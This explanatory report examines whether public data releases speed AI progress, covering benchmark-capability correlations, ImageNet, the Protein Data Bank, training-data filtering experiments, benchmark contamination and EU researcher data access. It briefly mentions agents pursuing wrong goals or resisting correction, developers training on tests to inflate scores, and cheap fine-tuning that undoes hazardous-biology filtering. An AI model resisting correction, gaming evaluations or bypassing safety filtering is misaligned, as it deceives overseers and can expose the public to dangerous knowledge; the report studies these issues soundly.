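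A property can matter even when the correlation is high. People are better off if a model repeats fewer falsehoods, even if that improvement came from making the model larger, with no separate work on it. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. The figure of "around half" also depends on what Ren and colleagues counted as a safety benchmark. They included GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The share would be lower without such exams.

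The grading rule sometimes matters more than the data. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The first scores better because it is more accurate. On the same set of questions, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. An agency that releases questions without a grading rule leaves users to choose the measure.

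One reply is that researchers can compare safety methods on a single model, so that differences in general capability don't affect the results. Ren and colleagues agree that this works in principle but doubt that researchers will do it consistently. BBQ's unambiguous questions were meant only as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

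The newer finding that four agent-safety benchmarks rank models differently is mildly reassuring, because their rankings should have been similar if all four mainly rewarded general capability. Individual benchmarks could still track capability, though, since one whose scores rise with capability would also disagree with one whose scores fall with it. Solanke describes a separate problem, that a model can look safe by refusing everything. The NESSiE benchmark addresses this by giving full credit only if the model both withholds forbidden information and provides information the user is allowed to have.

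The correlations may have changed since 2024. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool the best models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from general capability. Among the models they tested, ANLI scores had an 81.5% correlation with capability. A dataset that is useful for safety when an agency releases it could therefore measure little more than general progress a few years later.

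### Commercial demand, ease of grading or imitation

Researchers might neglect a task because nobody will pay for it, because they can't easily grade it, or because earlier papers didn't cover it. An agency would need to respond differently to each of these reasons, but it can only partly tell them apart from the counts.

Management is well paid and mostly digital but has only 1.4% of the examples, far less than it should have if money decided which benchmarks people built. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to verify. Researchers can check a program by running tests, but a manager's decision to reorganise a department may take years to judge. The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how hard each field is to grade. Wages are also a poor guide to what AI companies can sell. Programmers at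 those companies use the tools themselves, which could make software attractive even if every field were equally easy to grade.

The JobBench paper, by contrast, criticises workplace benchmarks for following economic value too closely. The two views are compatible, because a few recent benchmarks, such as GDPval, choose their tasks by economic value, while the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, as a group, don't match the distribution of economic value.

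Benchmarks also don't reliably follow what users say they need. Ott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they compared clinicians' needs with the available medical benchmarks. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administration, and there were no benchmarks for either. Hospitals would presumably pay for such help, so the lack of benchmarks is also some evidence against commercial demand as the main explanation.

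Imitation best explains why a few datasets dominate within a task. Koch and colleagues found that the researchers they studied kept borrowing familiar datasets even though they had made newer ones for their own tasks. Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks, and the elite institutions behind them, gain more standing. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. But those institutions may also make better datasets, and researchers need a shared test to compare their results. Imitation also can't explain why the first researchers chose one task over another.

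For safety benchmarks, it is harder to tell whether commercial demand or ease of grading explains what researchers test. Li, Fung and colleagues found that researchers test risks from outside an agent, such as malicious instructions, more than risks from within it, such as an agent pursuing the wrong goal or resisting correction. Commercial demand would explain this, because a company that buys an agent suffers directly if an attacker uses it to steal customer data. Ease of grading would also explain it, because an evaluator can plant an instruction in a web page and check whether the agent obeys it, while a hidden goal may never show up in a short test.

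Cheaper grading may make it possible to test whether grading costs explain why benchmarks for management and law are rare. The JobBench team had a language model check each answer against a list of specific requirements. Switching to a cheaper model cut the cost of grading a full run from about $40 to $2 or less, with almost no change in the scores. If grading costs do explain the rarity, such benchmarks should become more common as this method spreads. If they stay rare while programming benchmarks keep multiplying, commercial demand or imitation would be a more likely explanation.

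An agency can make it easier to grade AI systems on its data. For example, it could publish crash reports together with investigators' findings on the cause of each crash, so that evaluators could test whether an AI system reaches the same conclusions. It could also set up a public leaderboard. In Ott and colleagues' comparison, 35% of the popular datasets had one and none of the unpopular datasets did. Either step would probably attract developers as well as safety researchers.

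## Whether releasing data brings a capability forward

Requests, downloads and benchmark counts don't show whether releasing a dataset makes any capability arrive sooner. Several famous breakthroughs followed famous datasets, but nobody can observe what would have happened without those datasets. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training models that differ only in their data, though these models are much smaller than the ones most people use.

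### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. Its makers paid people online to label the images, and from 2010 to 2017 ran a yearly contest on about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as an error if none of the five was right.

| Year | Lowest error rate |
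|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a trained person has an error rate of about 5%. The large fall in error rate in 2012 came from AlexNet, the only neural network with many layers entered that year. It finished about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

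The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same images as the winner. So did the entrants of 2010 and 2011, whose older methods lowered the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points in a year. An official who checked on ImageNet in 2011 might reasonably have concluded that it had made little difference. After 2012 the data stayed the same, but the error rate fell by more than half in two years, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Better methods and faster computers must account for that fall. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which compares a hundred vision models tested on ImageNet, estimates that new algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months.

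AlexNet still needed a great many labelled pictures, so the data was probably necessary, though it wasn't sufficient. The contest mattered too. Deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later said that the field had largely abandoned networks of AlexNet's type until the 2012 result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* goes further and argues that a big labelled dataset doesn't drive progress without a shared competition. If so, ImageNet's hidden test answers and common scoring rule, which are evaluation data, helped speed up a general capability.

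It's much harder to say by how many years ImageNet brought the capability forward. Its pictures came from the web and its labels from paid workers, so another group could have built something similar. If one had done so in 2011, ImageNet's additionality would be about two years, however large the breakthrough that followed.

### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of these shapes, opened in 1971 with seven, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted shapes from the chain alone. DeepMind had trained it on the archive, which by then held more than 170,000 shapes, according to *Structural biology*.

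For most of the 49 years in between, something other than the archive's data limited progress. *Providing open imaging data at scale* points out that the deep learning methods behind AlphaFold did not exist when the archive began, and that few people could have predicted their success. DeepMind also relied on databases of protein sequences, a lot of computing power and a well-paid team. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* compares the archive's budget of about $5 million a year with DeepMind's total expenses of £595 million, a fraction of which went to AlphaFold.

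Yet no company could have replaced the archive cheaply. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, written by staff of the archive's European branch, cites an estimate that repeating all the experiments would cost around $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. That would have taken DeepMind's entire budget for more than twenty years. The staff also write that AlphaFold would not have been possible without the archive. They have an interest in saying so, but the developers' account supports them. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that DeepMind again took all its training and evaluation data from free public sources for the next version, in 2024.

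The Protein Data Bank grew largely because journals and funding agencies required biologists to deposit a structure as a condition of publishing it. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 biologists have contributed. If the archive had followed requests in 1990, it would have concentrated on the proteins that biologists were studying that year. It might still have done well, but nobody would have asked for a collection large and varied enough to train a neural network.

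The Protein Data Bank brought AlphaFold forward mainly by pooling protein structures. Laboratories would have worked out many of the structures without it, but a company would have had to collect them from thousands of laboratories and convert them to one format. Any single deposit probably had almost no effect on when AlphaFold arrived. An agency choosing three datasets to release this year is usually deciding about something closer to a single deposit than to the whole archive.

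### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that datasets, more than algorithms, might be what limits progress towards human-level AI. He looked at six well-known advances and measured how long each came after its main dataset and its main algorithm:

| Advance | Dataset and lag | Algorithm and lag |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising read speech, 1994 | Recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles, 1991 (3 years) | Hidden Markov models, 1984 (10 years) |
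| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 (6) | NegaScout, 1983 (14) |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Text from the web and news sites, 2005 (0) | Statistical translation, 1988 (17) |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Wikipedia and similar sources, 2010 (1) | Mixture of experts, 1991 (20) |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | ImageNet, 2010 (4) | Convolutional networks, 1989 (25) |
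| DeepMind's system plays Atari games, 2015 | A library of Atari games, 2013 (2) | Q-learning, 1992 (23) |

The average lag before a breakthrough was less than 3 years for datasets and about 18 years for algorithms. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016) concludes that cultivating good datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

The averages depend heavily on the starting dates. Wissner-Gross dated Watson's documents from their 2010 update, but Wikipedia had been online since 2001. He dated the Atari system's algorithm from 1992, but DeepMind first combined Q-learning with a deep network in 2013. He also dated GoogLeNet's algorithm from before 2014, when its design was new. With these three dates changed, the average lag is 4.2 years for datasets and 10.5 for algorithms. The lag for algorithms is still longer, but by a factor of two and a half instead of more than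 six.

A short lag also doesn't mean that the data caused the advance. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation results, presumably because its engineers were ready to use it. When a team collects data as the last step of a project, the data appears just before the advance.

The more serious problem is selection. In the wording that the blog beSpacific reposted, Wissner-Gross reviewed "the most publicized AI advances", so he left out every dataset that led nowhere. Ott and colleagues' count of barely used benchmarks suggests there are many of these. The table would look the same if only six of a hundred good datasets had led to breakthroughs within about three years, but an agency releasing one of the hundred would have had a 6% chance of success.

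A few slow successes would also change the result. Adding the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold 2, with a lag of 49 years, raises the original average for datasets from 2.7 years to 9.3. It would be fair to count the lag from a later date, since the archive may have been too small to be useful in 1971, but choosing that date requires the same kind of judgement as Wissner-Gross's other dates. His cases are decent evidence that good data often arrived late in the process, but poor evidence of what a new release would do.

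### Adding code to a language model's training data

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers report the models that didn't improve as well as those that did. Computer code is the most thoroughly studied example. Developers commonly train even conversational models on it because they believe it improves reasoning.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *To Code, or Not To Code* by training 64 models. In one experiment, they trained six models with 470 million parameters each (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Each model learned from 200 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from 0% to 100% across the six.

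Programming ability rose steadily with the share of code in the training data. The model trained on no code scored zero, and the model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code. Reasoning in ordinary language was 3.4% better at 25% code than with none, stayed roughly level up to 75%, and was 18.3% worse at 100%. World knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%. These gains and losses are relative, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. Models that began with plenty of code and then moved mostly to text reasoned more than 8% better than a model trained on text alone. The pattern was similar in models six times as large.

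Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a stricter test. They drew on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, though their training runs would have covered only part of it. They removed either the code or the mathematics and filled the gap with more of everything else, so every model saw the same amount of data. Here are the scores of their models with 5 billion parameters:

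| Training data | Programming | Mathematics | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.4 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Without code | 23.1 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Without mathematics | 34.1 | 26.7 | 45.8 |

Removing the data for a skill greatly reduced performance on that skill and changed performance on the others by two points or less. The team concluded that code does not improve reasoning in general, and that it competes with mathematics when the training budget is fixed.

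The disagreement with Aryabumi and colleagues is partly about what counts as code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, stripped of comments, and kept pages that mix code with explanation. They suspect those mixed pages produced much of the benefit that earlier researchers credited to code. Their own results on a set of olympiad problems conflict. Including code lowered scores by 47% in their main comparison, but in all four additional models they report, the version with code did better.

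Other results are also mixed. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained some models with code in place of text and others with code on top of it. Code made scores vary more across tasks and raised them on the best quarter of tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained with 25%, 35% and 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, more code went with worse answers about everyday physical situations and somewhat better ones about social situations. Three shares of code are few data points for a correlation, and the paper warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

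Data made for a task doesn't always help with it. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026), researchers kept 70% of the training data fixed and varied the rest. Adding more of a task's own data had a detectable effect on only 14 of 27 tasks. An agency that released data for 27 tasks might therefore see little effect on about half of them.

Better data can matter as much as more data. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of their mathematics data with samples that set out the reasoning in clear steps, without increasing the total. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, although scores on two sets of easier problems fell. The closest equivalent for an agency would be to add investigators' reasoning to old crash reports, which might help more than releasing another thousand reports without it.

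### Removing biology and medicine

Removing data from a training set is the closest experimental equivalent to an agency not releasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

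The team tested the models on questions about hazardous biology with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the non-profit research group publishes the models, lists the results:

| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
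| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. It kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they were shown, possibly because some wrong answers are easy to spot without knowing any biology. Filtering barely changed the model's general ability.

The filter did not stop models from doing well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. So a public dataset can give an AI system a new ability without further training, as long as the system can find and read the data.

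In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical fragments within them. With the fragments hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

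Deleting whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30. The difference suggests that models learned a lot of medicine from passages scattered through documents about other things. This also limits what an agency can achieve with a single dataset, because if the same facts appear across the web, developers will get many of them whether or not the agency releases its version.

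Proteins offer a cleaner test because a dataset of viral proteins is easier to separate from the rest of the data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on amino acid sequences. They then used the models to rank mutations by predicted effect and correlated the rankings with laboratory measurements.

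Going from the smallest model to the largest raised this correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 when the training data included them and by 0.071 when it didn't. For other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 in both cases. Six of the 31 viral tests, all six on retroviruses, account for more than half of the loss from excluding viral proteins, and some virus families showed little loss.

### What happens in larger models

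The filtering experiments suggest that better general models will still need special data, at least for now. Missing data mattered more in larger models, both for Rathi and Radford and for Maiwald and colleagues. Removing viral proteins had no significant effect on how the three smallest protein models predicted the effects of mutations, but it clearly affected the two largest. The small models were apparently too weak to use the data, so its absence did not limit them.

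Scale made up for part of the loss. The largest protein model trained without viral data did better on viral mutations than the smallest model trained with it, but had 375 times as many parameters. A developer who lacks a dataset might therefore make up for it by waiting for a bigger model, though a developer with both will do better still.

Supplying the data late is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing proteins and restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100, provided that someone has suitable text. An agency's late release can therefore still have most of its effect within days if a capable model already exists. Developers would still need time to build a usable tool.

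Nobody has published a comparable test on models close to the size of today's leading systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need more extensive filtering, and whether filtering can work for closely intertwined skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 study, the companies that filter data for safety don't publish how much they remove or what effect it has.

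An ordinary release probably has a smaller effect than the experiments measured. Researchers removed nearly all the data on a subject, while an agency usually adds one dataset to a subject that developers already have some data on. In Aryabumi and colleagues' models, raising the share of code in the training data from zero to 25% took programming scores from zero to a working level, but raising it from 25% to 100% multiplied those scores by only 2.6. A thousandth dataset of street images would presumably add far less than the first.

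### What developers can buy or make instead

Companies that train the largest models license archives from publishers and websites, pay specialists to write examples, generate text with other models, and buy reinforcement learning environments. They therefore no longer depend on data they can download for free.

Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Its actual spending may be quite different. The Protein Data Bank's annual budget is about $5 million, so $1 billion would fund it for about 200 years.

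Companies would be unlikely to spend this much on data if a lack of it weren't holding back something they want, so the constraint seems real. But because they are already paying to remove it, a public release adds less in the fields where they are spending. A free set of office tasks, for example, might save a company some money without giving it a skill any sooner. A release could help smaller developers and academics much more, since they can't outbid anyone for data. It would then change who has a capability, but perhaps not when the capability first appears.

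Generated data works best where a computer can check it. For programming, at least, it can be better than the public data it replaces. Aryabumi and colleagues started with training data made up only of code from the web and replaced 10% of it with generated programming problems whose solutions they had formally verified. Programming scores rose by 44.9% and reasoning scores by 9%. The generated set was private and small, at 3.2 billion tokens.

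Protein structures are a harder case. DeepMind's public database of AlphaFold predictions grew from about 300,000 structures in 2021 to more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Developers can now train on predicted structures instead of measured ones. But the predictions depend on the original experiments, and some are less reliable than others. Checking whether a prediction is wrong still requires a measurement.

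### When a public release has additionality

A public release is most likely to bring a capability forward when lack of data is holding it back, no cheap substitute exists, and nobody else can supply the data in time. An agency can get some evidence on each condition before it commits staff.

To test whether a lack of data is limiting the capability, the agency could give a trusted research group growing samples of the data. Suppose the group fine-tunes a good model to identify the causes of crashes, and the model is right 60% of the time with 1,000 reports, 70% with 5,000, and 71% with 25,000. Releasing another 100,000 similar reports would then probably achieve little, and the agency should find out whether better descriptions or a better model would help more. If accuracy were still climbing steeply at 25,000 reports, the case for a full release would be strong. The group should use the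 most capable model it can get, because the protein experiments suggest that the benefit of useful data may not show up with a weak model.

To judge whether a dataset has substitutes, an agency should estimate what it would cost someone else to produce data good enough for the same purpose. For the Protein Data Bank, that was about $19 billion. For ImageNet, it was the price of labelling pictures from the web, which several organisations could have paid. Street images are now closer to the ImageNet case, since carmakers collect their own. The agency should also ask whether a model could learn the same facts from scattered sources, as Rathi and Radford's models seem to have done with medicine.

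Even when data is expensive to obtain, releasing it may not bring a capability forward if another organisation already has it and is about to share it, as a bank might in the fraud example. The only holder of the data can be sure that releasing it will bring the capability forward, provided the other conditions also hold.

When a public body holds data that is hard to get elsewhere, the data is most often a record of the body's own decisions, such as which benefit claims an AI system picked for investigation. If a state withheld those records, an auditor would have to find the claimants one by one and ask them.

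## Supply of and demand for evaluation, auditing and monitoring data

Companies hold much of the data that people need to check AI systems, so demand-driven release is only one possible reason why safety-relevant data is scarce. Few people may be asking for it, the company that holds it may be refusing many requests, or publishing it might do more harm than good. These explanations apply quite differently to evaluation, auditing and monitoring data.

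### How published tests leak into training data

Evaluation data is the easiest to get. Universities, non-profits and companies publish benchmarks that anyone can download, including roughly 200 for safety, and developers want good tests as much as safety researchers do. But developers train their models on the web, so published benchmarks can end up in the training data, which makes them less reliable as tests.

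*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways test questions get into training data. A crawler may collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions may repeat the questions. Someone may build a fine-tuning dataset from similar questions and answers. Or a developer may add the test to get a higher score. Deleting exact copies leaves paraphrases and translations in the data.

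Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model A can answer 60% of them without having been trained on them, but 20 were in its training data and it has memorized the answers. It gets those 20 right, plus 48 of the other 80, and scores 68. Model B can answer 65% and had none of the questions in its training data, so it scores 65 and ranks below Model A despite being the stronger model.

Contamination affects real rankings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which covered 20 benchmarks, found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, and researchers often use public ones as a clean starting point for experiments. When leaked examples received zero credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Giving zero credit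 can overcorrect. Model A would drop to 48, although it can answer 60. Scoring it only on the 80 unleaked questions would give the right figure if they were as hard as the rest.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, for this reason. The test consists of real bugs from open-source projects, and AI developers often train their models on the same projects. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it.

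An outsider usually can't tell how much of a model's test score comes from memorizing the test. Some commercial models could fill in incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method for detecting such exposure.

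Contamination affects some scores more than others. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public test. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, but many of the leading models did about as well on both. A public test can still be useful for some comparisons after it has leaked, though users need a fresh test to find out which ones.

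### FrontierMath and its held-out problems

Keeping a test private can slow leaks. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how this works and who has to trust whom as a result.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

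Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a record score of about 25%. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch acknowledged that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

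The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The difference from OpenAI's reported score isn't evidence of cheating, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch used a newer set of problems.

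A holdout set of 50 can catch only fairly large effects. Suppose a model solves about 25% of problems and OpenAI's access to the other 250 gave it no advantage. Its scores on the two sets would still differ by chance, and 95% of the time the difference would be within about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. The holdout would expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but probably not one that had gained five points from them.

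### Open tests compared with private ones

Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can audit a test's tasks only if they can read them. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI encouraged others to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
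|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers public | Anyone can repeat the test and find errors | Contamination |
| Questions public, answers private | Outsiders can still check the questions | People may solve them and post the answers |
| Everything private | Questions leak more slowly | Outsiders have to trust the owner |
| New questions every few months | Little time for leaks | Costly, and scores from different months are hard to compare |

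Even a fully private test can leak when it is used. An evaluator testing a model that runs only on a company's computers has to send the company the questions and rely on it not to keep them for training.

An agency that gets many requests for graded test questions may therefore do best not to publish every question. It could release a sample, let outside experts check the rest under an agreement, and have a trusted body such as a university run the tests. The agency also has an advantage over most test makers because it regularly publishes new records, which existing models can't have memorised. For example, an agency that releases river gauge readings on a fixed monthly schedule gives forecasters a new test each time, at almost no extra cost.

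### What auditors can see now

Auditing data is harder to get because the developer usually has the training records and internal test results, while the employer, bank or public body using the system has the records of its decisions. Journalists, academics, regulators and people affected by those decisions have reasons to want this data.

Developers publish some of this information when they release a model, but they mostly choose what to include. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores large developers on how much they disclose about topics such as training data. The average score in its 2025 edition was 40 out of 100.

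A legal duty to publish doesn't always produce much data. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits for bias by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers, found audits from only 18. The city lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law.

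### How researchers request data under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried a demand-driven approach. Its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), "vetted researchers" can request internal data from these services, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains. They must use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, or to check whether a company's measures against those risks work.

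The data can include results of experiments on users, records of changes to moderation software, and other material that companies don't normally show outsiders. Many of these platforms use AI to recommend and remove posts, which makes much of the data auditing data for AI systems.

The European Commission set out the procedure in a separate regulation. A researcher applies for data from one service at a time. A regulator in the researcher's country can make a first assessment, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most of these services, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" stating which data to share and how. The company can then ask for changes, enter mediation or challenge the request under Irish law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of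 the Digital Services Act*. The researcher then gets the data once the parties have signed any agreements they need.

### Six hundred expected applications and 49 real ones

Before the Article 40 data access system opened, researchers said they would use it heavily. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 of the 116 respondents expected to send a total of 602 applications in the first year, including 448 in the first six months. The application portal opened on October 28, 2025. By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months later, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about 11% of what those 103 researchers alone had expected to send in the first six months.

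The survey probably exaggerated demand, since the regulator sent it through research networks and asked people to pass it on, and respondents could say they would apply without committing to it. Respondents also foresaw reasons they might not apply. Funding was a worry for 58%, the application process for 47% and meeting the compliance requirements for 45%, and 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from researching these companies.

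*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that regulators had not approved a single application for vetted access by mid-September 2026, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The one conflicting account, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), says that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch's own press release says only that it is requesting the data.

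*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one refused application for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down in February for failing five of seven criteria. For example, they hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers. Goanta and Iamnitchi both worked at universities, but the team had sent documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland. They also hadn't said enough about data security or justified the amount of data and the period they asked for.

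Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so they knew more about the process than most applicants. They accept some blame for applying before regulators had published much guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. A small newsroom or a tenants' group would struggle to do that, so an official who measured demand by counting applications would see little from either.

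Researchers request public data directly from the company under a separate provision, Article 40(12). X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters, according to a talk that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used companies' own access programmes, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing. The Commission has since fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* reports.

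### What changes for ChatGPT in 2027

The same rules will soon cover the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Commission classified it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask, for instance, how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites.

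It isn't clear how much further they could go. The classification rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may get records of how ChatGPT finds sources but not of how it answers someone in a mental health crisis.

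Commercial rivals have a different route to data. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reported in July 2026 that binding EU rules require Google to share search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. These companies want the data to improve their products and don't have to show that their work concerns a systemic risk. The EU is therefore opening company data for building AI as well as for checking it. If the rivals get their data before the people checking AI do, the law will have caused some of the tilt toward building AI that critics expect from users' requests.

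### Incident databases and reporting laws

Monitoring data comes mostly from the companies that run AI systems, but anyone can collect news reports about failures. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, takes submissions from the public. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The database had more than 1,200 incidents by the end of 2025. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

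The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses software to scan news articles and sort them into events, and it can add hundreds in a month. It is larger largely because its software can process far more news than volunteer editors can, and because it also counts hazards, which could have caused harm but didn't.

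Both collections miss failures that no journalist hears about. They will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but may omit a program that quietly rejects good tenants. They also don't record how often people use each system. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter.

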